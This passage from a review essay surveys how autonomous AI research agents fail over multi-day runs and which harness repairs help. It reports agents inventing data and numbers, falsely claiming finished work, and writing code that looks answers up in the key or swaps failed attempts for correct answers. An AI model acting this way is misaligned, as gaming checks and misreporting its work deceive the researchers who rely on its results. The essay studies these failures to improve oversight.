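*Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues that recording a lesson is useless unless it reaches the agent that has to act on it. For example, a pilot experiment may reveal that a metric is broken, but the next plan may still use it. A reviewer may object that a claim has no support, and the writing agent may only polish the wording. Early versions of the team's system, Sibyl, saved findings like these without changing what the agents did next. Similarly, the coding agent in Trehan and Chopra's project made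 up settings even though the real ones were already in its project folder.

Sibyl's current design sends each lesson to a particular role as something to act on, such as a check for the planner or a limit on what the writer may claim. To audit this, Wang and colleagues looked for cases that link a signal in one iteration to a trace of it in the files and a changed action in a later iteration. They found eight clear cases, with a median delay of one iteration and a maximum of three. These cases don't show how many lessons had no effect, and the team doesn't claim that Sibyl outperforms other systems.

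An operator can still use the same audit on any system with a notes file, by checking whether each lesson in the file altered a later plan, code change or claim. If a lesson altered nothing, the agent may have had no occasion to use it, or the lesson may never have reached the agent that needed it.

### A record that keeps its history

Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, protects a run from some losses. Mishra-Sharma recommends instructing the agent to run the tests and then save its work to Git after every meaningful step. If a later change breaks something, the agent or a person can return to an earlier version. But Git has no built-in way to record that a sentence in the paper depends on a particular experiment.

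*XScientist* (Luo, 2026) adds these links. It stores hypotheses, experiment attempts, observations, claims and reviews as separate objects. Each has a hash, a code computed from its content that changes if the content does. Agents can't overwrite an object through the system. A correction creates a new object that points to the old one, and failed or cancelled attempts stay in the history. A program can check whether the evidence for each claim is present and unchanged. This doesn't help with events that the agent never recorded.

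To test fault detection, Luo takes records of real computations, damages them in a fixed set of ways, and counts how many faults of each kind the checks catch. The test also includes undamaged records, because a check that rejected every record would catch every fault. Luo compares XScientist's checks with ordinary Git, with hashes of every file, and with hashes of the data after formatting differences are removed.

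Hashing every file is a strong baseline for detecting damage, since changing a single character changes the hash. Hashes can't reveal that a claim never had any evidence, but XScientist's links should help with that. The test measures whether a record is intact, so a badly designed experiment with perfect records would pass. Luo didn't test whether agents recover better from interruptions when they have such a record.

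### Restarting an agent that stops

Agents often stop before they have finished. Mishra-Sharma calls this "agentic laziness" and gives the example of an agent proposing to continue tomorrow because it is getting late. A common remedy is the Ralph loop. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* describes a plugin that stops the agent from ending the session and gives it the original prompt again, with its files and Git history in place. In Mishra-Sharma's sample command, the loop restarts the agent until it declares the task "DONE", up to 20 times.

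The weak point is that the agent decides when it is done. In its work on harnesses for building software, Anthropic found that agents confidently praise their own output even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Restarting doesn't help if the agent relies on a faulty check, like the one that reported 41 of 41 experiments complete when four had never started. The Boltzmann solver project had a better safeguard, because Claude could compare its results with those of CLASS, an established program. Even so, Claude tested its code for a while at only one set of cosmological parameters, and passing those tests was little evidence that the code worked at others. The solver eventually agreed with CLASS to within 1% on the main outputs, but it was not acceptably accurate in every regime.

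In the Codex rerun, Kirgis and colleagues used a stricter loop that let the agent stop only when a budget ran out and gave it an outside review at each restart. The agent spent all its money on a paper that still wasn't good enough, so the loop kept it working but didn't make it choose better work.

Anthropic got better results by using separate agents to do the work and judge it. Before each stage of a software project, the two agents agreed on what would count as finished. The evaluator then operated the program as a user would and failed the stage if any score fell below a threshold. At first, the evaluator found real problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Anthropic fixed this over several rounds of reading the evaluator's logs and rewriting its prompt. In one comparison, a single agent built a game maker whose characters did not respond to the controls, while the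 full harness built one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. To test a research paper in a similar way, an evaluator would have to rerun the experiments.

When an experiment fails in AutoResearchClaw, the system diagnoses the error, writes a fix and runs the code again. It then decides whether to accept the result, refine the experiment, or go back to choosing a hypothesis, keeping a record of the failure. The system completed all ten topics with this component but only six without it, even with three attempts at each topic.

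### Several teams at once

A restarted agent usually continues with the same idea. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) instead spreads the search over several teams. The standard setup has three analyst agents to propose experiments and six experiment agents to run them, with no central planner. All the agents can read the current best program, the log of every experiment, a discussion forum and lists of dead ends.

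The agents first discuss possible directions and form a team around each. Other agents criticise proposals before anyone uses computing power on them. If a result is only slightly better than the current best, an agent repeats it with a second random seed before accepting it. When a team has run a number of experiments without an improvement, for example ten, the agents return to discussion and can merge, split or replace teams.

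Gao and colleagues compared this system with Autoresearch, in which one agent repeatedly changes a program and keeps the changes that help. Both used the same underlying model. Two of the tests involved training a small language model for five minutes at a time and measuring how many bits it needed to encode each byte of unseen text (fewer is better).

| Test | AutoScientists | Autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
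| Experiments needed to get from 0.998 to about 0.978 bits per byte | 34 | 65 |
| Accepted improvements, starting from an already tuned program | 7 in 93 experiments | 0 in 100 experiments |
| Average leaderboard percentile on 24 biomedical tasks | 74.4 | 66.1 |

The test with the tuned program is the most relevant to long runs, because the easy improvements were gone. Both systems received the same list of dead ends, but the list alone was not enough to help the single agent, which kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. The first improvement AutoScientists found, a change in the order of a normalisation step, was not among Autoresearch's 100 attempts.

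If each experiment had the same chance of success in both systems, all seven improvements would come from AutoScientists only about 0.5% of the time. But experiments within a run build on each other, and the comparison appears to rest on one run per system, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. AutoScientists had also produced the tuned program, in 50 earlier experiments. The seven improvements together lowered the result from 0.9777 to 0.9730, and one of them only recalibrated the starting program's score to allow for noise.

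Gao and colleagues removed parts of the system on four tasks and found that no single component explains the gains. When each agent worked alone, without feedback or shared records, the score for predicting communication between cells fell from 0.924 to 0.435. On a drug-safety task, the same change made little difference (0.867 to 0.853), but removing the analysts lowered that score to 0.738.

The systems had equal budgets for experiments but not for model calls, and AutoScientists used more tokens. Every task also had a numerical score, but in the shadow evaluations nobody could have told the teams which direction was working best. These results therefore don't show that parallel teams would have rescued the TabPFN paper.

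### Referees that run the code

Near the end of the 936-agent study, one laboratory's agents founded a journal. Maier reports that it handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. In a test, referees that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The agent editing the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

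At these rates, an objection barely helps distinguish drafts that hide the flaw from drafts that disclose it. If submissions are split evenly between the two, an objection raises the probability of a hidden flaw from 50% to only 52%. An agent that revises until the referee stops objecting may therefore keep revising a paper it has already corrected.

Reading the code worked better. When the referees stopped during a credit outage, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One submission's program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key, another's prompt contained the functions the model was supposed to discover, and the third's script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Three papers are too few to estimate a detection rate.

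A guest editor also tested referees' criticisms by running them as scripts. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, compared with 20% of the minor ones. Referees' objections are therefore useful as suggestions for tests, but even a major objection is not enough to reject a conclusion. Many agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same families of models, which is a reason to use a different model for checking.

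AutoResearchClaw checks the numbers in a paper with a program instead of a referee. During the experiments, it records every measured value and its condition in a registry that the writing agent can read but not change. After the agent drafts the paper, the program looks up each number under the right condition, which should catch both invented numbers and real ones attached to the wrong experiment. The program rejects the paper if any number in the abstract or results has no match.

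When Liu and colleagues removed this check, accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten, but three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced. A manual audit found no fabrication in the papers written with the check in place. Builders therefore shouldn't judge a safeguard by paper scores alone.

The registry can't detect a pointless experiment. One topic was a comparison of cross-validation methods, which test a model repeatedly on data held out from training. In the fully automatic run, all eight methods showed exactly zero bias and zero variance. The registry accepted the zeros because they were real measurements. Another check had warned that the conditions gave identical results, but the run continued because the warning couldn't stop it.

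### Human checkpoints

Liu and colleagues also tested where human guidance helps most. They ran the same ten topics in seven modes, from no guidance to approval at every stage. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| Mode | Stages with guidance | Valid papers | Average score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-auto | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Before the experiment only | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
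| After the experiment only | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Three fixed gates | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Co-pilot | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Phase boundaries | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-step | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

In co-pilot mode, the system receives guidance on the literature, hypotheses, experiment design, analysis, draft and final quality check. Early guidance made experiments feasible, for example by cutting one design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Late guidance kept claims within the evidence but couldn't supply missing results. On the cross-validation topic, the guidance included an instruction to check that the methods gave different outcomes, and the co-pilot run avoided the row of zeros.

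The team scripted the guidance for these runs, and no person took part during them. The results therefore show what well-aimed advice can do but don't measure how well a busy researcher would give it. The script for the cross-validation topic included a warning about the same fault that spoiled the automatic run, which a live expert might not have anticipated. That topic's score came from the system's own quality gate, one of the stages where co-pilot mode intervenes.

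Liu and colleagues conclude that more oversight isn't always better, because approvals at unimportant stages add noise. This conclusion is less certain. Step-by-step mode covered all six co-pilot stages, so it is hard to see why extra approvals would lower the score by two points. A difference in acceptance as large as 7 of 8 against 5 of 10 would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The intervention totals in the paper's text, 19 for co-pilot and 29 for step-by-step, also differ from those in its table. The comparison between co-pilot and full-auto is stronger, and it supports using human time on the experiment design and the final claims. Three fixed gates, at the literature, design and final-quality stages, take less human time and produced a valid paper on every topic.

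### When more machinery doesn't help

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tested whether extra tools automatically improve a system. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, a system with separate agents for proposing hypotheses, choosing experiments and carrying them out. When its logs grow too long, another agent condenses them. In one task, Albert had to design a material from 40 compounds using noisy measurements, and each experiment after the first 15 lowered its score.

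Rowstron and Chadha tested four models in four versions of the system. One version could only use the instruments, one could also write code, one could also keep general lessons from earlier runs, and one could do both. They ran each combination of model and version 50 times, which gives much better evidence on variation between runs than most studies of long research runs provide. They found "surprisingly little automatic benefit" from the added code and memory.

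The effect depended on how each model used its tools. With code, Gemini 3.1 built large optimisation programs and averaged about 159 experiments. It found the best materials on average, but needed many experiments and a lot of time to do so. GPT-5.4 wrote smaller scripts and averaged about 35 experiments, or 22.5 when it also had memory. Many of the larger programs exceeded the time or memory limits. Rowstron and Chadha also warn that code can lead to long debugging loops, and that memory can supply stale advice or narrow the search.

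In early tests, some of Albert's agents also gained unintended memory by reading the logs of previous runs instead of rediscovering the answer, so the team had to isolate each run. If agents can access old files, testers may mistake copied answers for better research. The material task, however, was a numerically scored optimisation problem and did not test whether memory preserves a goal or an instruction over several days.

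A repair can also become unnecessary. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish prematurely as it approached its perceived context limit, and that compaction didn't solve the problem. The harness therefore cleared the whole context and started a fresh agent with written handoff notes. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't finish early, so Anthropic removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into short stages. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes more generally that assumptions built into a harness stop being true as models improve. When Anthropic removed many parts of the harness at once, performance fell and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so it switched to removing one at a time.

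Kirgis and colleagues tried having a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, make the repairs. It had the pilot results, the full agent log and the OpenClaw documentation, but it overreacted to a single example, and none of its changes seemed to address the basic problems. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have contributed. The team's own rule requiring 48 hours of exploration also failed.

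Anyone repairing a six-day harness has little evidence to work from. Running one version 50 times, as ARIA did with Albert, would cost up to $150,000 in model credit at $3,000 per run. Shorter tests are cheaper, but they may miss faults that appear only after days. This is one reason the evidence for many repairs is still thin:

| Failure | Repair with the best evidence | Result and main weakness |
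|---|---|---|
| Forgotten instructions | Reload a fixed instruction file on every turn | Weak support: the Codex rerun did this and still had nearly all the same failures |
| Recorded lessons that change nothing | Send each lesson to the role that must act on it | Wang and colleagues traced eight successes, without a comparison |
| Stopping early | Restart the agent while budget remains, with an outside review | The agent spent its full budget, but the paper was still poor |
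| Crashes that end the run | Diagnose the error, fix the code and rerun | Ten topics completed instead of six, with three attempts at each |
| Early commitment to one idea | Parallel teams with a shared record | Seven improvements against none, on a task with a numerical score |
| Code that does not do what the paper claims | A checker that reads the code | Faults found in all three submissions examined, a very small sample |
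| Invented numbers | A registry of measured values that the writer cannot change | Without it, three of five accepted papers contained invented values |
| Wrong conclusions | Turn criticisms into code and run them | Overturned the conclusion for 77 of 156 major criticisms, in papers that referees had already questioned |
| Badly designed experiments | Human guidance on the design and the claims | Average score of 7.27 against 4.03, with scripted guidance |

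## Which failures come from lost coherence

A repair helps only if it addresses the cause of the failure. A better notes file can help an agent that forgot a page limit, but not one that has all its results in view and still draws the wrong conclusion. A tester can often tell these cases apart by rerunning the failed step under different conditions.

### A procedure for assigning a cause

A failure comes from lost coherence if it is absent in short tasks, grows with the length of the run, and shrinks when someone restores the missing information. If it appears in the first hour or persists after a fresh start, it has another cause, such as poor judgement, missing know-how, training that rewards optimism, or the lack of a verifier.

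A long history can also do harm when nothing is missing. In the stock-trading simulations by Menon and colleagues, models continued another model's drift even though the correct instruction was in their context throughout. An agent in that position is too consistent with its past, and a fuller memory might make it worse. A fresh start removes this influence along with any forgetting, so the tester needs another condition to separate them. Starting from a copy of the run saved just before the failure, the tester runs the step many times in three versions:

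1. The agent continues with its original context. Its failure rate is *L*.
2. The agent continues with the same context, but the harness first repeats the original instructions and plan in full. Its failure rate is *R*.
3. A new agent gets the same step with a short, correct summary of the work so far. Its failure rate is *F*.

*L* − *R* measures forgetting, *R* − *F* measures the pull of the history, and *F* is the rate that would remain in a short task. If the rates are 60%, 35% and 30%, forgetting accounts for 25 points and the history for five, while the other 30 don't depend on the length of the run. Estimating these rates takes many repetitions, since a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points after 20 attempts and 11 after 80. The harness should also repeat all the instructions, because repeating only the broken one would point the agent to its mistake.

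Sun and colleagues came close to running the third version in the Agon project where paper writing began too soon. A single model with only a snapshot of the project immediately identified the unmet conditions. This is the clearest case of lost coherence so far, but it comes from one project.

Trehan and Chopra tried something like the second version. They put the planned settings in a configuration file, told the coding agent to consult it in every task, and had the agent log each session. They say the logs helped, but the agent still sometimes followed habits from its training data instead of the written instructions, and the growing pile of logs became hard to manage. They didn't compare runs with and without these files, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

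When a fresh agent fails too, the tester can change something other than memory:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing know-how | State the technical fact the agent lacked | The failure disappears |
| Poor judgement | Supply all the facts and ask only for the decision | The failure remains, but a stronger model or more reasoning reduces it |
| Training that rewards optimism | Ask for a verdict on raw logs of known successes and known failures | The errors mostly run toward success |
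| No verifier | Add a reliable check and let the agent respond to it | The agent repairs the fault |

Trehan and Chopra's projects include likely examples of the first and third causes. One plan assumed that Dreamer could learn from a fixed set of recordings, but Dreamer has to collect new experience as it trains. Their paper-writing agent described work as "the first ever paper" in its field regardless of the results. Trehan and Chopra suspect that models learn this optimism when people reward agreeable answers during training, but they didn't test this.

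### Resets, reasoning and time in the six-day runs

In the shadow evaluations, the TabPFN run crashed 14 times and the Personas run five times, which provided an unplanned test of lost context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that these resets changed the outcome.

The agent with more resets got the lower score, 1 out of 6 against 2. But the two agents worked on different questions, and different people graded them, so a one-point difference means little. The timing of the failures is more informative. If the resets were spread evenly over six days, there is an 84% chance that the Personas agent had none in its first five hours, when it settled on its method. For the TabPFN agent, the chance of no reset in the 14 hours it took to reject all its approaches is about 26%. A reset can't explain a decision made before it, but it could explain later faults, such as a tenth page in what was meant to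 be a nine-page paper.

The engineering also held up for the whole run, which would have been unlikely if the agent had generally lost track of its work. But engineering mistakes are easier to notice, because a program that calls a missing file crashes and reports an error, while no error appears when an agent forgets how long it meant to explore.

With more reasoning, the literature reviews and writing were better than in the pilots, but the main failures remained. More reasoning lets the model think longer before each action but doesn't recover anything a summary has dropped, so the improvement suggests that weak individual steps were part of the problem. Kirgis and colleagues also revised the harness and its instructions after the pilots, which may explain some of the improvement.

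They also suspect that the agents would not have reached a positive result even with several more weeks. The only direct test was the 24-hour extension, after which the experts still rejected both papers, but one extra day is weak evidence about what would happen over several weeks.

### Supplying the research direction

When an AI scientist system chooses its own question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both. *Into the Unknown* supplied the research direction and still got no valid submission, so a poor choice of question can't be the only cause of failure. The benchmark didn't test systems without a supplied direction, so its results don't show how much the direction helped.

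Lee and colleagues allowed restarts, each of which began with the agent assessing the state of its workspace. This gave the agents repeated chances to notice what was missing, but most failures remained. The restarts were a weaker test than a true fresh start, because the agent judged its own work and the workspace still contained its faulty checks.

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in the same harness with the same maximum context of a million tokens, but Opus 5 passed 59.5% of the benchmark's integrity items and Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%. The harness can't account for that difference. The newer model may have better judgement, or it may keep better track of a long context, but the scores don't show which.

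### Research judgement without a long run

If poor judgement is a separate problem, it should also appear when an agent has no long history to lose. Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ForeSci* with 500 decisions about AI research. In each task, the agent must decide, as of a past date, which direction will gain momentum, which bottleneck to work on, how a team should rank its options, or which conference community suits a project. The agent can consult a library of papers published before that date, and later papers provide the answer key.

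Averaged over four models, the three agent designs scored about 0.64 out of 1 for agreement with what happened next, compared with 0.62 for the models alone without the library. The agents were better at tying their answers to evidence than a simpler system that only retrieved papers, but their decisions were hardly better. One agent scored 0.89 for evidence and 0.20 for agreement on a planning task. It ranked the evaluation of embodied agents (agents with a body, such as robots) last because the tools were immature, while the answer key ranked that gap first.

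Tian and colleagues call this "evidence-to-decision drift", although it happens within a single answer, not over time. The agent has relevant evidence but attaches it to the wrong decision. The researchers then added a check before the final answer. For a bottleneck question, for example, the agent had to separate observed failures from their causes. The mismatch fell by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 3, and agreement with later developments rose by 0.028. These improvements are small, so the check solves only a little of the problem.

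*ForeSci* is good evidence that models can show weak research judgement without a long run. However, its answer key records what researchers did next, which is not always what they should have done, so a sound but unfashionable choice can score badly. The models it tested also date from 2025, so it can't show how much of the problem remains in current models.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap across more than 25,000 runs on bounded problems, such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out a hidden circuit. In 68% of the runs, the agent collected some evidence and then didn't use it. It changed its mind because of contrary evidence in only 26%. These rates include routine work in which the agent may have had no belief to change, but agents also ignored evidence in 60% of the runs on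 problems that required hypotheses.

In the same study, the researchers copied steps from earlier runs into an agent's history before it began. In routine computational work, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to beat the usual success rate. In harder tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, the agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run. By then the history contained most of the solution, so the improvement isn't evidence that memory had been the obstacle.

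Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4% of the explained variation in success to the model's reasoning ability and only 1.5% to the harness. Their conclusion that better harnesses can't repair these failures goes too far for long runs, because they compared two basic ways of prompting a model and calling tools and didn't test the memory systems that keep a run going for days. The models also ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and such a wide range increases the share of variation attributed to the model.

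### A proof on the third day

Mathematics is different because a computer can check the result. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes a run by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) in which a research system using instances of a non-public Anthropic model proved a well-known open conjecture about quantum computing.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis studied polynomials of degree *d* whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. A variable's influence is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that variable flips, averaged over all inputs. They conjectured that if the polynomial varies appreciably, at least one variable has an influence no smaller than a fixed power of 1/*d*, however many variables there are. The proof establishes this with a bound of about 1/*d*⁶. It follows that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no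 questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the input than a classical computer needs. Swayne (2026) writes in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that such an advantage requires structure.

The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons to believe the proof: Lean certified it, and human experts have gone through it and understood it.

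A run can therefore last for days and still succeed. But this problem required less coherence than an open-ended study does. The goal was a single mathematical statement that had not changed since 2009. A lemma that Lean has accepted also stays proved, so an agent can rely on it even after forgetting the proof. In an empirical study, an agent that forgets how it obtained a number may also forget which dataset the number describes.

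People chose the question for both the proof and *Into the Unknown*, so the choice of question can't explain why the proof succeeded and *Into the Unknown* produced nothing valid. Fast, complete checking is a likely reason for the difference. But the models and harnesses also differed, and Aaronson doesn't know how much the harness contributed compared with the model. One success is also not enough to estimate a success rate.

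### What researchers blame

Mitchener and colleagues make the strongest claim for the importance of coherence, writing that research agents can take only a limited number of actions before losing it and that this limits the depth of their findings. Valuable findings grew steadily during Kosmos runs, which relied on the world model, and this supports the view that memory limits how much a system can do. The evidence on depth is weaker, because Kosmos was least accurate when it combined analyses with the literature, which is where shared memory should help most. *ForeSci* found that agents also connect evidence to conclusions badly within a single answer.

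Kirgis and colleagues put more weight on judgement and creativity. They point to failures in much shorter tasks, such as trick questions that models still get wrong because they don't question the premise. Their co-authors proposed other causes, including "epistemic lock-in" (holding to an early belief despite the evidence), short-sightedness, and functional fixedness (the inability to see a new use for something familiar). The label Kirgis and colleagues prefer, "creative problem solving", does not yet explain the failures because, as they concede, it describes what the task required, while the other terms describe how the agents failed.

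Giving new agents the question, the data and a bare list of failed approaches would help distinguish these explanations. If the TabPFN agent suffered from lock-in, the new agents should propose something different. If it lacked creativity, they should propose more of the same. The main agents rarely started afresh in this way, so the study doesn't settle the question. The test would take little compute because the new agents would only need to write proposals.

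Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, blame the way developers build models. Published papers report what worked and leave out failed attempts and the unwritten craft of the laboratory, so models can't learn from these papers when to give up on an idea. Training on human preferences then pushes models toward familiar answers. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did.

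Bisht and colleagues also asked 12 models from four developers to propose new hypotheses based on 102 papers in materials science and biology. On the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between repeated answers from one model and 0.64 between answers from different developers' models. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. The models gave similar answers without any autonomous run, so lost coherence can't be the cause. The result doesn't show that preference training is the cause either, because all the models had also been trained on much the same literature and were responding to the same paper. Bisht and colleagues say only that the result is "consistent with" their explanation.

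The paper by Bisht and colleagues isn't fully independent support for the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, because Kevin Jablonka and N. M. Anoop Krishnan co-wrote both. Bisht and colleagues also accept that lost coherence may play a part. They want each system to keep a lasting record of its beliefs and its confidence in each one, and they exempt mathematics from their argument because a proof assistant can check a result within seconds.

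Ding and colleagues emphasise missing verification. Of the 24 working systems they examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records that others need to reproduce a run. Only one of the nine closed-loop systems had outside validation within the loop, and that system predates language models. These figures show how hard it is for outsiders to check the work, but not that the agents would have done better research with a verifier.

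The Lean proof is better evidence that missing verification explains the failures, but the six-day runs show the limits of that explanation. In those runs, a reviewing subagent identified many of the right faults and rejected the drafts about fifteen times, but the agents still responded mostly by adding caveats. Missing verification is a better explanation for why mistakes survive than for why agents make them. A check also helps only if the agent can find something better to do next.

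### The failures sorted by cause

No study has applied the full procedure to a long research run. The table gives the most likely cause of each failure on the available evidence. Failures are marked "mixed" if they have more than one plausible cause or if nobody has tested them well enough to separate the causes.

| Failure | Cause | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions that vanish from the context | Coherence | The first compaction summary dropped about a third of the rules |
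| Conditions in project files that no agent checks | Coherence | A single model with a snapshot noticed them at once |
| Misremembered functions and a paper that omits its motivation | Coherence | The information was in early files that the agent did not reopen |
| Finished work done again | Coherence | It follows from the definition, but there is little evidence of how often it happens |
| Invented settings | Mixed | The real settings were on file, but habits from training persisted after reminders |
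| Broken limits on pages and exploration | Mixed | Forgetting fits the page limit, but one agent broke the exploration rule within five hours |
| Implementation drift | Mixed | It starts at an obstacle, even in short tasks, and later agents inherit the substitute |
| Endless small revisions | Mixed | The history may hold the agent to its idea, but nobody tried enough fresh starts |
| Weak conclusions from several sources | Mixed | Kosmos did worst at these, but *ForeSci* found a similar fault in single answers |
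| Outdated software libraries | Other: training data | The agent had the correct instruction |
| Similar ideas from separate runs | Other: training | Models from different developers converge without a long run |
| Early commitment to one idea | Other: judgement | It happened within five to 14 hours |
| Unused or badly timed spending | Other: judgement | Agents could check their budgets at any time |
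| Accepted shortfalls and dropped experiments | Other: judgement and optimism | Agents often recorded the shortfall themselves, and there was no deadline |
| Underpowered tests and weak baselines | Other: judgement and know-how | Agents chose them early, and similar faults appeared in short experiments |
| Choosing a method by its test score | Other: no safeguard | It appears as soon as the test results are visible |
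| Overstated claims | Other: probably training | Drafts exaggerated whatever the results were |
| Invented data | Other: no verifier and failed code | All seven models did it in short tasks |
| False claims of completed work | Mixed | Some checks omitted part of the plan, while others tested only the form |
| Real numbers from the wrong experiment | Mixed | Agents may lose track of the source or copy carelessly, and nobody has rerun the step |

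Failures with several causes often begin with a poor decision and get worse because later steps build on it. In the tree-search project, Claude Code responded badly to a slow program by switching to an actor-critic, even though it had the plan available. Later work then followed the new script. A reminder before the switch would probably have done little, but a fresh agent could have caught the change afterwards by comparing the script with the plan.

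### Fabrication worked through in full

The two kinds of fabrication, invented data and false claims of completed work, need separate answers.

Models also invent data on short tasks, so lost coherence isn't needed to explain it. When Yang and colleagues set impossible tasks in which the real data were missing, every model produced synthetic data. The shadow evaluations also suggest that long histories aren't the cause. All five invented or misreported results came from subagents, which usually have less history than the main agent. If long histories caused fabrication, the main agent should have produced more of these results. However, the comparison is imperfect because the main agent was instructed to double-check the subagents and may have delegated the work that was easiest to fake.

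Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no sign that integrity gets worse in longer runs, which also counts against lost coherence as an explanation. But their score covers every kind of mismatch between a paper and its records, so it could hide a rise in one rare kind.

Nobody has tested whether repeating the ban on invented values reduces fabrication during a long run. The closest result comes from the short tasks, where changing the instructions affected how openly the models disclosed synthetic data but not how often they produced it.

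Pressure to report numbers and the lack of a check on them explain fabrication better than lost coherence does. In PRBench, the fabrication began when the code failed and the agent still had to hand in numbers. In AutoResearchClaw, invented values reached accepted papers once Liu and colleagues switched off the registry of measured numbers.

It is harder to tell whether false claims of completed work come from lost coherence. Claude Fable 5's "41/41" checker would have exposed the missing experiments if it had worked from the original plan, so at least part of that failure came from losing track of what had been done. But lenient checking was common in *Into the Unknown*, and some checks only confirmed that files existed. An agent that accepts such a check as proof has standards that are too low, and repeating the plan may not raise them.

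A tester could check whether lost coherence causes an agent to invent data by saving a run at the moment its simulation fails and continuing from that copy in four ways. One version changes nothing, one repeats the full instructions, one gives the task to a fresh agent with a correct summary, and one lets the agent submit "the simulation did not run" as an acceptable answer. About 80 attempts per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in fabrication from 40% to 20%. The attempts should come from many different failed simulations, since 80 copies of one run would describe only that run. If repeating the instructions lowers the rate, forgetting is part of the cause. If only permission to report failure lowers it, adding that option to the harness would help more than improving the agent's memory.
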